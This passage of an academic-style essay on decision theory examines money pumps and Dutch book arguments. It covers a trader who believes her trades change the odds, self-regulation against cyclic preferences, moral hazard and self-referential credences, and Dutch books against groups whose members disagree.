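The argument would be circular if Learning Elimination were the independence axiom in another form, as it first appears to be, because defenders of ambiguity aversion reject that axiom. Elga and Gustafsson reply that Learning Elimination concerns only what she prefers after learning something, and that several theories which permit ambiguity aversion are compatible with it. Their example is a lottery with 500 numbers. Once she knows that the winning number is 5 or 18, it would be strange to compare two tickets by what they would have paid on number 300. The requirement that a small charge make no difference to her preference excludes people who use ambiguity only to break ties. Elga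 and Gustafsson don't count such people as ambiguity-averse, because such people behave just like certain expected-utility maximisers.

The most direct answer is again resolute choice. A trader who resolves before the announcement to keep her ticket, and then does so, pays nothing extra. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that philosophers have used resolute choice to block arguments like theirs, and they cite published criticisms of it. They also acknowledge that their conclusion needs an analogue of the converse Dutch book theorem, one showing that people with suitable preferences are safe from such pumps. Finally, they concede that they have not answered the many objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

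Others defend the preferences without discussing trades. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Richard Bradley argues that people may permissibly value chances non-linearly, so that an increase in the chance of something good often matters more when the chance is low. That would explain why someone prefers a known one-third chance to a chance that may be anywhere between zero and two thirds. His argument leaves open what she should do when the bookmaker offers to cancel the announcement for a cent. If she accepts Elga and Gustafsson's other assumptions, she will pay him. To keep both her cent and her preferences, she will have to stick to a plan that she would no longer choose.

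## A cycle of trades when the trader thinks trading changes the odds

The diner who paid a penny to get back to mushroom pizza could not defend the trades by disputing the odds. Another trader could make the same kind of cycle of trades and have a good defence, if she thinks each trade improves her chance of winning a prize.

Suppose a machine will pay its owner $100 if it runs tonight. Its dial has settings A, B and C, and is now at A. The bookmaker charges the owner $1 each time she moves the dial. He says every setting gives the machine a 50% chance of running and only the final setting matters. She pays to move the dial from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The bookmaker then writes out her results.

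| | Machine runs | Machine does not run |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves the dial alone | $100 | $0 |
| She pays for three moves | $97 | −$3 |
| Difference | −$3 | −$3 |

According to this table, she has lost $3 in every state. Her sequence of trades looks like the standard money pump, which *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* also describes with three swaps at $1 each.

But the trader thinks that the machine has a jam, and that each move of the dial loosens the jam and adds 2 percentage points to the chance that the machine will run, whatever setting the dial ends on.

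| Moves | Setting | Chance she believes | Fees | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 50% | $0 | $50 |
| 1 | B | 52% | $1 | $51 |
| 2 | C | 54% | $2 | $52 |
| 3 | A | 56% | $3 | $53 |

Each move costs her $1 and is worth $2 to her. Unlike the diner, she would accept the first trade even if she knew about the other two in advance, since she thinks the whole series leaves her $3 better off on average.

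### Why the loss is not sure by her lights

The bookmaker's table is a dominance argument. Dominance is the rule that if one option gives a better result than another in every state, it is the better option. The rule is sound if the states are equally likely whichever option she takes. Suppose the machine has a chance *p* of running whatever she does. Leaving the dial alone is worth 100*p* dollars, and paying for three moves is worth 100*p* − 3, so she loses $3 whatever *p* is. But if the chance is *p* when she leaves the dial alone and *q* when she moves it, moving gains her

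100(*q* − *p*) − 3 dollars.

This is positive whenever the moves add more than 3 percentage points. The bookmaker therefore needs her to agree that the chance is the same whether or not she trades, which she denies, but not that it is 50%. If dominance held without this condition, no student would have reason to revise for an exam, since she would rather have had the evening free whether she passes or fails.

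Decision theorists have two ways of handling acts that affect the states. In one, from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), they weight each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. The trader reached $53 this way, using 56% for the row in which she moves the dial and 50% for the row in which she doesn't.

The statistician Leonard Savage instead used states that do not depend on the act. Gustafsson follows him in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where a state of nature settles everything the agent is uncertain about except what she will choose. If her choice affects whether the machine runs, a state has to specify what the machine would do for each choice she could make, so "the machine runs" is not a suitable state.

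| State | Result of moving, compared with leaving alone | Her credence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs either way | −$3 | 50% |
| Runs only after three moves | +$97 | 6% |
| Runs only if left alone | −$103 | 0% |
| Runs in neither case | −$3 | 44% |

Her average gain is 0.94 × (−$3) + 0.06 × $97 = $3, as before. The two methods agree here because she thinks moving the dial causes the improvement and is not merely a sign of it. Savage's states also show why she rejects the charge of sure loss, since she gives some credence to a state in which she comes out $97 ahead.

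The bookmaker's claim that only the final setting matters excludes that state, but his 50% figure alone would not. Suppose that moving the dial shakes up the mechanism, so that a machine that would have run may fail and one that would have failed may run, with each of the four states equally likely. The chance of running is then 50% whether or not she moves the dial. If she agreed, she would consider the three moves a bad buy, because she would be paying for the same prospect she already had. But they would not be a sure loss, because in one of the four states they would win her $97.

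So the bookmaker has to know how the machine works to show a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a loss that follows from the agent's own beliefs and values with one that requires the bookmaker to have superior factual knowledge. Anyone can work out that the trader with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails will lose, using only those credences. The jam trader's credences aren't enough to show that she will lose, because according to them she probably made a sensible purchase.

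A bookmaker who knows more than the trader breaks Gustafsson's rule for exploiters. But in a note Gustafsson mentions a weaker condition, suggested by Briggs, that the exploiter should behave as the agent expects. The bookmaker meets this condition, since he takes $1 and moves the dial as the trader expected. She can still answer him, because in *Money-Pump Arguments* the victim must end with something just like what she could have kept for free, except that it is certainly worse in some respect she cares about. By her beliefs, a 56% chance of $100, minus the $3 she has paid, is not a worse version of a 50% chance of $100. Dougherty describes the victim of a standard money pump as worse off financially and better off in no respect. The trader accepts that she is $3 down but says she has a better chance of $100 in return.

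### Whether her preferences are cyclic

The trader thinks a machine at setting A has a 50% chance if nobody has touched it and a 56% chance after three moves, so she treats these as different options. If we list her options by their history, she prefers each to the one before it: A untouched, B after one move, C after two, and A after three. No option appears twice, so her preferences don't form a cycle. The bookmaker may say that she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, but he is using "A" for both the first option and the last.

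The post *a confusion about preference orderings* says the money-pump argument assumes, among other things, that the options are coarse enough that past trades don't affect what the agent now prefers. This is reasonable for pizza, since an earlier swap for pineapple doesn't make a slice of mushroom any better, but not for a machine that changes when the dial is turned.

The general problem is how finely to distinguish the things a person may prefer, which philosophers call the individuation of outcomes. In an example from John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic, but staying at home makes him a coward only when the alternative is mountaineering. Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different if and only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson discusses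 both the example and the principle in *Money-Pump Arguments*. His own rule differs in detail, but he also allows the man to care about cowardice.

By Broome's test, the trader can treat her two versions of A as different, since it is plainly rational to prefer a less jammed machine. But she doesn't really need the test, because her final outcomes are only sums of money, and the two versions are different prospects since they differ in how likely each sum is.

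This puts her in a stronger position than someone who claims to dislike being money pumped for its own sake. Such a person may say that a slice less a penny is worse when she could have kept the slice for free than when she could not. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that the lost opportunity is a sunk cost by the time she makes the choice, and that caring about it is irrational. The jam trader attaches no value to having made three moves, so if someone offered to clear the jam for nothing, she would accept and keep her $3.

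### How many moves the belief can excuse

Her theory about the jam doesn't justify paying forever. At 2 points a move, the chance that the machine will run reaches 100% after 25 moves, with the dial at B. She then gives no credence to any state in which another move helps, so if she pays $3 to go round from B to B again, the $3 is a sure loss by her own beliefs.

She might think the chance of success never quite reaches 100%. Suppose she thinks each move removes 4% of the remaining chance of failure. The first move again adds 2 points, but later moves add less. The 17th is worth $1.04 to her and the 18th just under $1, so if each move costs $1, she should stop after 17.

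After 101 moves, she has paid $101 for a machine that can pay her only $100. Even if it runs, and would not have run without her moves, she ends $1 down. If she had left it alone, she could not have lost money. So if she cares only about money, she is worse off whatever she believes about the jam.

More generally, a charge of sure loss holds under any belief about the trader's influence if the *best* result of trading is worse than the *worst* result of refusing. The coin book, taken alone, passes this test. The three moves fail it because $97 is more than nothing. The two pennies at the Allais switch also fail it, because a trader who thought moving the switch made tails more likely could say she was buying a better chance of $1 million.

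To show that someone is inconsistent, and doesn't just have unusual beliefs about cause and effect, a bookmaker can therefore either get her to agree that the trades don't affect the states or keep selling until the fees exceed anything she could win.

### When the belief is false

If there is no jam, the trader is $3 poorer every night than she would have been, however sincere her belief. Her mistake is like that of someone who pays 55 cents for a $1 ticket on a fair coin, except that she is wrong about how her moves affect the machine.

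Experience should correct her eventually, but it may take a long time. Suppose she is 90% confident in the jam and otherwise accepts the bookmaker's account. By her estimate, three moves then add 5.4 points on average and are worth $5.40. She will stop buying when her confidence falls to 50%, because the moves are then worth only the $3 they cost. If the machine really runs on half of all nights, each night gives her only slight evidence against 56%. If she updates by Bayes's rule, her confidence will take about 300 nights on average to fall to 50%, and she will have spent about $900 by then.

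She would learn much faster by buying 24 moves on one night. By her theory, the machine should then run with 98% probability. If it doesn't, her confidence in the jam drops from 90% to about 26%, and she stops. A bookmaker can therefore keep her as a customer longer by selling her only three moves a night. If she had started out certain about the jam and the 2 points, even 300 nights would not change her mind.

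It is fair to criticise her for this, because with $900 at stake she should have looked for a quicker test or asked a mechanic. But the criticism is about how she handles evidence, and the bookmaker could make it without selling her any moves.

### When the belief is only an excuse

If a trader can escape the charge by claiming that trading improves her chances, it may seem that anyone can. One comment in the forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* makes this point about values, saying that you can always explain a pump away by claiming that the victim gets utility from being pumped. The reply is that the victim of a true pump ends with strictly less than she started with, intangibles included. That is correct as a definition, but an observer who sees only the trades can't tell whether the victim received something intangible, or whether she believes in a jam.

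Once nobody can touch the dial any more, he can test whether she believes in the jam by asking what she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the machine runs. If she does believe in it, her price should be 56 cents after three moves and 50 cents after none. If she says 50 cents in both cases, she has paid $3 and thinks the machine is no more likely to run than before.

The bookmaker can also show the trader a second machine whose dial has no effect on the mechanism. The jam trader will stop paying once she is convinced of this, but someone who simply likes B better than A, C better than B and A better than C will keep paying. Gustafsson assumes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if a combination of preferences would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in *some* possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. On this assumption, a person with cyclic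 preferences among the settings themselves can't defend them by pointing out that the first machine has a jam.

A stricter answer would allow only beliefs that the trader's evidence supports. Gustafsson restricts preferences in a similar way. He says that it is irrational to care about certain differences between outcomes, and he acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. Restricting beliefs would deal with a trader who invents a jam whenever someone catches her in a cycle. It would also make the argument less general, because the bookmaker would have to show that her evidence doesn't support a jam before he could accuse her of irrationality. A defender of the money pump doesn't need this restriction, since Gustafsson's argument starts from preferences and isn't meant to detect irrationality from a list of trades.

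### Cyclic preferences without the excuse

A person with truly cyclic preferences might still keep her money by choosing carefully. Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, defends a rule for doing this called self-regulation, which Gustafsson discusses.

The rule is an answer to a money pump that works on people who look ahead. Suppose the diner, who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, has a slice of onion. The bookmaker will make her up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. He first offers to leave her with her onion and make no more offers if she pays him a penny. If she declines, he offers to swap her onion for pineapple, and if she declines that too, he offers to swap it for mushroom.

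Working backwards, she sees that she would accept the mushroom at the end, because she prefers it to onion. She would accept the pineapple before that, because she prefers it to mushroom. Her choice at the opening offer is therefore between onion less a penny and pineapple. She prefers the onion even at that price, so she pays the penny. She could have kept the onion for free by declining every offer.

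Self-regulation requires her to avoid, where she can, any option that might lead through permissible choices to a result she would not have picked from everything available at the start. She would not have picked onion less a penny, because plain onion was also available. So she declines, takes the pineapple, and pays nothing.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that the backward reasoning still applies, so it is irrational, given her preferences, to refuse the penny deal. Ahmed answers that even if she is irrational, nobody has exploited her. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he wants to know whether the preferences are rational. He no longer needs to show that she loses the penny, only that her preferences conflict with what reason requires of her. He and Ahmed therefore disagree partly about the purpose of money pumps.

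Gustafsson also describes a pump that does take money from someone who follows Ahmed's rule. A random draw gives the diner one of the three slices, each with probability one third. Before the draw, the bookmaker offers to cancel all further dealings for 1 cent. If she refuses, he will let her pay 2 cents to swap whichever slice she gets for the one she prefers to it.

| Draw | She refuses both offers | She pays before the draw | She refuses, then swaps |
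|---|---|---|---|
| Onion | Onion | Onion, less 1 cent | Mushroom, less 2 cents |
| Pineapple | Pineapple | Pineapple, less 1 cent | Onion, less 2 cents |
| Mushroom | Mushroom | Mushroom, less 1 cent | Pineapple, less 2 cents |

She knows that after any draw she will want to swap, so if she refuses the opening offer, she faces an equal chance of each slice, less 2 cents. If she accepts it, she faces the same chances less 1 cent, so she pays the 1 cent. Self-regulation doesn't help, because given the full list, she would have picked neither of the results she can expect. She ends up 1 cent worse off in every state than if she had refused both offers.

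Like the Allais pump that needed a fair coin, this one depends on her accepting the stated chances. Suppose she thinks the draw has a 50% chance of giving onion and a 25% chance each of giving mushroom and pineapple. Refusing and swapping would then give her a 50% chance of mushroom and a 25% chance each of onion and pineapple. Paying the cent would give her different chances, and her preferences among single slices don't determine which mixture she should prefer, so she may keep her cent. If she does pay, the loss is sure unless she thinks paying affects the draw.

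### Bets that change what they are about

The trader at the dial pays openly for moves that she thinks will change the odds. Betting can also change beliefs and events in less obvious ways. When it does, a person's betting prices no longer reveal the credences she had before anyone offered her a bet.

In "Truth and Probability", Ramsey wrote that proposing a bet to someone may change her opinion, much as introducing a charge to measure an electric field alters the field. Suppose the trader began with only 30% confidence in the jam. A move would be worth 60 cents to her, and she would not pay $1. But when the bookmaker quotes a price, she may reason that nobody charges for a useless dial. If her confidence rises to 60%, a move becomes worth $1.20 and she buys it. Her purchase reveals what she believes after hearing the offer, and the bookmaker may have created that belief by making the offer.

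A bet can also give the bettor a reason to interfere with the event. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where someone insured against fire may take less care to prevent one. Suppose the trader can oil the machine, which raises its chance of running from 50% to 60%, or slacken a belt, which lowers it to 40%. She would pay $5 to avoid the effort of either job. A $100 ticket that the machine will run is worth $60 − $5 = $55 to her, because she would oil it. A $100 ticket that it will *not* run is also worth $55, because she would slacken the belt.

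A bookmaker who treats her prices as credences will think that they add up to 1.1 and that she is incoherent. He offers her both tickets at $54 each, hoping to collect $108 and pay out $100. She buys the ticket on running and refuses the other. With both tickets she would receive $100 whatever happened, so she would have no reason to oil the machine. The second ticket would therefore raise the value of her holding from $55 to $100, and she would pay no more than $45 for it. The bookmaker put the chance of running at 50%, so he expected to make $4 on the ticket he sold. Once she has oiled the machine, he will lose $6 on average.

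Small stakes reduce the problem. The trader wouldn't do $5 worth of work to raise the expected value of a $1 ticket by 10 cents, so her price for the ticket is 50 cents, which matches her credence of 0.5 if she leaves the machine alone. But stakes can also be too small to be useful, because people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles", as Ramsey observed (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

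The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze developed a theory of choice for people who can influence events in ways that an observer does not see. In his theory, such a person values a bet by the best odds she can bring about, and may want to know early which bet she holds so that she can act on it. This suggests another way to check whether the trader at the dial believes in the jam. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets $100 if the machine runs or if it does not. If she learns the coin's result before she can buy her three moves, she will buy them when she needs the machine to run and expect $53. Otherwise she will leave the dial alone and expect $50, so her average is $51.50. If she learns the coin's result only afterwards, moving the dial is as likely to hurt her as to help, so she leaves it alone and expects $50. Early news is therefore worth $1.50 to her. It is worth nothing to someone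 who thinks the dial has no effect, or who just enjoys moving it.

A credence can affect the truth of a claim even if nobody bets. The philosopher Michael Caie's paper "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) discusses claims that are true only if the person's own credence in them is low enough. For example, suppose a sensor reads the trader's credence that the machine will run, and the machine runs if that credence is below 0.5 and stays off otherwise.

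If her credence that the machine will run is 0.6, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it runs, and it will not run. If her credence is 0.3, she will sell the ticket for 30 cents, and the machine will run and she will owe $1. A bookmaker who knows about the sensor can make her lose whatever her credence is, provided that she buys and sells at the price that matches it. The converse Dutch book theorem guarantees only that some state on the list leaves a coherent trader no worse off. When she buys at 60 cents, that state is "the machine runs", which can't occur while her credence is 0.6.

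Caie used such cases to argue that incoherent credences can be rational. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between each credence and the truth, counting true claims as 1 and false ones as 0.

| Credence that it runs | Credence that it does not | What happens | Total inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | It runs | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | It does not run | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
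| 0.5 | 1 | It does not run | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

No coherent credences are more accurate than those in the middle row. The credences in the last row are more accurate, but they are incoherent because they add up to 1.5. If the bookmaker may make one $1 bet with the trader on each claim and choose which side to take, she also loses less with the incoherent pair (50 cents) than with the coherent pair ($1).

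Caie has also criticised Bas van Fraassen's calibration argument for coherence. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains that a person is calibrated, roughly, when her credence in claims of some type matches how often claims of that type are true. The jam trader can check her calibration by counting the nights on which the machine runs after three moves. With the sensor, she would fail that check at any fixed credence, because the machine would never run if she kept her credence at 0.5 or above and would run every night if she kept it lower.

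One can resist Caie's conclusion by denying that we should choose credences for their effects. On this view, a belief should fit the evidence, and the accuracy gained by adopting an incoherent pair of credences is no more a reason to adopt it than a cash prize would be. But this leaves the trader without a safe credence, because once she settles on a number and works out what the sensor will do, her evidence supports a different one. She can still protect her money by refusing to bet on the machine.

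## Two bettors with different credences

A bookmaker can make a certain profit from two people whose credences differ, even if each person's credences are coherent.

Suppose Ruth has credence 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow, and Leo has credence 0.4. The bookmaker charges Ruth £0.75 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and buys an identical ticket from Leo for £0.45.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
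| Ruth | +£0.25 | −£0.75 |
| Leo | −£0.55 | +£0.45 |
| The pair together | −£0.30 | −£0.30 |

By her own credence, Ruth expects to gain 0.8 × £0.25 − 0.2 × £0.75 = £0.05. By his, Leo expects to gain 0.6 × £0.45 − 0.4 × £0.55 = £0.05. Neither faces a sure loss, since Ruth comes out ahead if it rains and Leo if it stays dry, but together they lose £0.30 whether or not it rains. The bookmaker needs no opinion about the weather, because his profit is the gap between his two prices. If Ruth and Leo had traded with each other instead, they would have kept the £0.30 between them.

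We can work out the bottom row without a probability of rain, but only by adding Ruth's money to Leo's. If they are strangers, it is hard to say who has lost the £0.30. A second-hand bookshop makes the same kind of profit when it buys a novel from one customer for £2 and sells it to another for £4, and we wouldn't conclude from this that the customers are confused.

Ryder's *Consequences of a simple extension of the Dutch book argument* (1981) extended the argument to people who disagree in this way. Ten years later, Donald Gillies used a Dutch book against a group to introduce what he called intersubjective probabilities, which belong to a social group rather than to one person. He thought these were the right probabilities for confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports scientific hypotheses. He applied the argument only to groups whose members have a shared purpose and can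 communicate well. Kopec's *A New Group Dutch Book Argument* (2017) repairs the argument and concludes that the resulting norms apply to fewer groups than Gillies intended.

### A couple with one bank account

In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, Christensen (1991) imagines that a bookmaker approaches him and his wife. His credence in rain is 25%, and hers is 50%. The bookmaker bets $1 against Christensen's $3 that it will rain, then bets $2 against his wife's $2 that it will stay dry. Each of them considers their own bet fair. If it rains, the couple lose $3 and win $2. If it stays dry, they win $1 and lose $2. They lose $1 either way, and because they share a bank account, the loss falls on both of them.

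Christensen thinks the couple may still reasonably disagree about the weather. If two people can together be open to a Dutch book when neither is irrational, being open to one does not by itself prove irrationality. Anyone who uses a Dutch book to criticise a single person has to explain why that person's case is different.

Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, say that he accepted Dutch books against credences held at one time and objected only to those that combine one person's bets at different times. A defender of the books he accepted must still explain what they show besides a loss.

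### One mind and two

One such account treats the loss as a sign of an existing fault. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) develops this idea from the work of Brian Skyrms, who found it in Ramsey. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on how the options are described, and he argued that anyone whose credences broke the laws of probability would choose in this way. Armendt calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency. A person has it if she gives the same thing two different values at once and those values guide her choices. A bookmaker who notices can sell her the thing at the higher price and buy it back at the lower.

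The trader who paid £0.60 for tickets on A and B and sold one on "A or B" for £0.50 had two prices for the same bet, which would have been a fault even if she had never met a bookmaker. Ruth and Leo price the same ticket differently from each other, but each has only one price for it.

Easwaran and Stern illustrate the difference with an example. In 2018, three friends, here called Ana, Bea and Carl, are discussing whether a NASA rover will launch and whether it will land safely on Mars.

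| | Credence in launch | Credence in landing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 30% |
| Bea | 90% | 60% |
| Carl | 40% | 60% |

Carl shares one credence with Ana and the other with Bea, but together they make him incoherent, because he is more confident that the rover will land than that it will launch, and it can't land unless it launches. He will sell a $100 ticket on the launch for $45 and buy a $100 ticket on the landing for $55, which leaves him $10 down. If he collects on the landing, he must also pay out on the launch, so he loses at least $10 whatever happens.

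The bookmaker could instead buy the launch ticket from Ana and sell the landing ticket to Bea at the same prices. Ana and Bea's combined loss would match Carl's in every state. But Carl knows that a launch ticket pays whenever a landing ticket does, and he still prices the launch ticket lower, so he can find his mistake without consulting anyone. Ana and Bea each price the launch ticket higher than the landing ticket. Ana could think Bea is far too optimistic, but she would find nothing to correct in her own credences.

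This answers Christensen's challenge for credences held at one time, because the couple's loss is not a sign of the fault that the Dutch book is supposed to reveal. They share the loss because they have a joint account, but neither of them puts two prices on the same bet. However, the case against Carl now depends on the claim that it is a fault to value one thing in two ways, and the bookmaker's profit doesn't help prove that claim. Armendt accepts this. He says the norm stands on its own, and that it is hard to find a more basic principle to support it. He also thinks the fault may be minor, and that a person might have good reason to tolerate it if she were richly rewarded for being inconsistent.

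Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, argues that one person's incoherence and a disagreement between two people both come from uncorrected Byzantine faults. The term comes from computer science, where a faulty processor may report different values to different parts of a system. If nothing detects the fault, parts that need to agree may be unable to. Miller compares this to two people who add up the same restaurant bill and get different totals. Two people can't settle the matter by majority vote, and if they split the difference, they assume that both made errors that exactly cancel. Because he attributes incoherence and disagreement to the same kind of fault, he finds no principled reason to count only incoherence against ideal rationality.

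The comparison works well for the restaurant bill, which has one correct total, so at least one person must have made a mistake. It is less convincing for the weather. Ruth may have read a forecast that Leo has not seen, and each credence may be right for the evidence behind it. If so, the difference isn't a fault in either credence. Carl's two prices can't be explained this way, because he has the same evidence when he sets both.

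### One probability function for the whole group

Pettigrew (2022), in the three-part blog series *Should we agree?*, states that a group can be made to lose money in every state, through bets each acceptable to the member who takes it, if and only if no single probability function fits all the members' credences. The ordinary Dutch book theorem and its converse are the special case of a group with one member.

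The members can violate this condition even if they have no opinions about the same claims. In Pettigrew's example, one person has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, and another has credence 0.8 that it will be rainy and windy tomorrow. No probability function can fit both credences, because rain and wind together can't be more likely than rain.

His proof treats the group's credences as a point in space. For Ruth and Leo, the point is (0.8, 0.4). Rain corresponds to (1, 1) and dry weather to (0, 0), since the claim is true for both of them or false for both. If a single probability function fit both credences, their point would be a weighted average of (1, 1) and (0, 0). Every such average has the form (*p*, *p*), so (0.8, 0.4) is not one of them.

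If a group's point lies outside the set of weighted averages, a theorem of geometry guarantees that a flat boundary separates the point from the set. The bookmaker can work out what to trade from the boundary's direction. Here he should sell Ruth one ticket for each one he buys from Leo, so that the payoffs cancel. Ruth will pay up to £0.80 and Leo will accept as little as £0.40, so the bookmaker could have taken up to £0.40 from the pair, and he took £0.30.

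If one probability function fits every member, the group is safe from a Dutch book because every bet a member accepts is worth its price according to that function. A single coherent trader is safe for the same reason.

Miller describes a variation in which two people who agree can lose money because one of them thinks they disagree. Suppose Ruth has credence 0.8 in rain. She also has credence 0.8 that Leo's credence in rain is 0.4, and credence 0.2 that it is 0.8, like hers. The bookmaker sells her the rain ticket for £0.75, as before, and a second ticket for £0.15 that pays £0.20 if Leo's credence is 0.4. If Leo's credence is 0.4, the bookmaker buys a rain ticket from him for £0.45. The pair then lose £0.30 on the rain tickets and gain £0.05 on the second ticket, for a net loss of £0.25. If Leo's credence is 0.8, the bookmaker buys the rain ticket from him for £0.85. The pair then gain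 £0.10 on the rain tickets and lose £0.15 on the second ticket, for a net loss of £0.05.

This is consistent with Pettigrew's condition because Ruth and Leo still disagree about what Leo's credence is. If Leo knows his credence is 0.8, he gives zero credence to the claim that it is 0.4, while Ruth gives that claim a credence of 0.8.

### Pettigrew's objection and his alternative

Pettigrew proves this result but doesn't think it shows that groups ought to agree. In the second post of *Should we agree?*, he objects that a Dutch book is only one series of decisions that people might face. The same credences might lead to very good choices in other situations, and the benefit could outweigh the loss to the bookmaker. His objection applies equally to Dutch books against one person.

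He proposes to judge credences by how well they would guide us in the decisions we might face, weighting each decision by how likely we are to face it. For example, suppose Ruth and Leo are each offered one ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1. Someone with credence *p* in rain buys if the price is below £*p*. Averaged over the possible prices, they gain *p* − *p*²/2 pounds if it rains and lose *p*²/2 pounds if it stays dry. We can compare the pair's total with what they would get if both had credence 0.6.

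| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 0.8 and Leo at 0.4 | £0.80 | −£0.40 |
| Both at 0.6 | £0.84 | −£0.36 |
| Gain from agreeing | £0.04 | £0.04 |

Together, Ruth and Leo do better in both states because Ruth stops buying at prices between £0.60 and £0.80, while Leo starts buying at prices between £0.40 and £0.60. They buy as many tickets on average as before, but pay less for them.

Pettigrew's general argument builds on work by Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein. He shows that, under certain assumptions about which decisions people are likely to face, any group whose credences don't fit one probability function could switch to credences that do and get a higher average total payoff in every state. This meets his objection to the Dutch book because the comparison includes the decisions in which disagreement helps.

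Unlike the Dutch book argument, Pettigrew's also requires probabilities for the offers, though neither uses a probability of rain. If every price were below £0.40 or above £0.80, Ruth and Leo would already make the same choices and would gain nothing by agreeing. The assumptions behind Pettigrew's theorem rule this out, but a real couple might disagree about which offers to expect, and so about how much agreement would be worth.

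The argument also does not show that each member would judge agreement to be good for herself. Ruth expects to do £0.02 worse if she moves from 0.8 to 0.6, because she thinks she will turn down some good bets. Leo also expects to do £0.02 worse if he moves. Each expects the other's move to bring in £0.06, so each expects the total to rise by £0.04. If they keep separate accounts, each would like the other to change but would rather not change.

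A similar conflict arises when the goal is accuracy. Kopec (2012), in *We ought to agree*, shows that any group whose members disagree can become more accurate by averaging their credences, and argues from this that what is rational for the group can conflict with what is rational for its members. If we measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, moving both Ruth and Leo to 0.6 lowers their total inaccuracy from 0.40 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.80 to 0.72 if it stays dry. But Ruth, who thinks 0.8 is the right credence, expects the move to make her less accurate.

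### When a group should use one set of odds

In the third post of *Should we agree?*, Pettigrew limits his conclusion to groups that aim at the highest total payoff, or the highest total accuracy, and have some way to reach agreement. A group of sworn enemies doesn't have that aim. He also points out that a shared purpose, which Gillies required, is not quite the same as that aim. People may join together to protect an ecosystem while some have relatives whose farms would suffer, so the best policy for the ecosystem might not give the members the highest total payoff.

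A couple with a joint account comes much closer. Easwaran and Stern quote a reply to Christensen from the philosopher Rowbottom. He finds it plainly irrational for a husband and wife to keep making bets that lose joint money whatever happens when they could talk to each other. He says he discusses any significant investment with his own wife first.

Easwaran and Stern agree with Rowbottom about investments, but think the couple can ignore the bookmaker in the car park. People rarely meet one, and until the couple do, their disagreement about rain may cost them nothing. It could cost them money in the shop, though. If she expects sun and buys a picnic, while he expects rain and buys a joint to roast, they will waste money on one of the meals. If they had talked, they might have settled on pasta, which would do in any weather.

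The same reasoning applies to larger groups. In another of Easwaran and Stern's examples, Paul and Mitch are congressmen from the same party. Paul thinks the stock market has a 2/3 chance of rising in March, and Mitch thinks it has a 1/3 chance. Paul ties the party's fortunes to the market, so that it gains 1 point in the polls if the market rises and loses 2 if it falls. Mitch arranges for it to gain 1 point if the market falls and lose 2 if it rises. Neither expects his own arrangement to hurt the party, but with both in place the party loses 1 point whatever the market does. Paul and Mitch want the same thing and could have coordinated, so Easwaran and Stern think they should have. They would not criticise Paul for losing points through a clash with a member of the opposing party, who may be delighted by the result, or with a wealthy donor whom the law forbids him to consult.

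Easwaran and Stern argue that Paul and Mitch can't simply agree on a joint plan and keep their own opinions about the market, because the two men can't foresee every choice they will face. They therefore need to agree in advance on how much possible gain would justify a given risk, and a credence supplies exactly that ratio. Easwaran and Stern allow that we could call this an "institutional" credence, distinct from what each man privately believes, though they doubt that the two are as separate as this suggests. The distinction seems useful for a household. Ruth and Leo could agree to make all their bets on rain as if its chance were 0.6. They would then refuse to buy at £0.75 or sell at £0.45, and could still disagree about how likely rain is.

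If the members can't talk once they have learned different things, they may do better to accept the risk of a Dutch book. Pettigrew imagines that Ada will see the first of two tosses of a fair coin and Baz will see the second. They can start with the same credences but can't talk after the tosses. If Ada sees heads and Baz sees tails, her credence that both tosses landed heads rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and his falls to 0. A bookmaker could then make a Dutch book against them. They could prevent this by ignoring what they saw and staying at 1/4, but Pettigrew shows that this policy would be worse.

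Suppose each bettor is offered a ticket that pays £1 on two heads, at a price equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1. On average, they make a combined £0.0625 if they ignore the evidence and £0.125 if they use it. To be sure the bookmaker can't exploit them, they have to give up information that would earn them more on average in ordinary decisions.

A group of this kind is sometimes safer than its credences suggest. *Bets on hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2011) discusses people with common goals and the same initial credences who seem open to a Dutch book once they see different things. Suppose three players each get a black or a white hat, decided by a separate toss of a fair coin. Before anyone looks, they all have credence 3/4 that the hats are not all the same colour, so any of them will pay $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if that is true. Each player then sees the other two hats but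 not her own. At least one of them must see two hats of the same colour, which lowers her credence to 1/2, so she will sell such a ticket for $2. If the bookmaker sells one ticket to a player for $3 before anyone looks and then buys one from her for $2, the group loses $1 whatever the colours.

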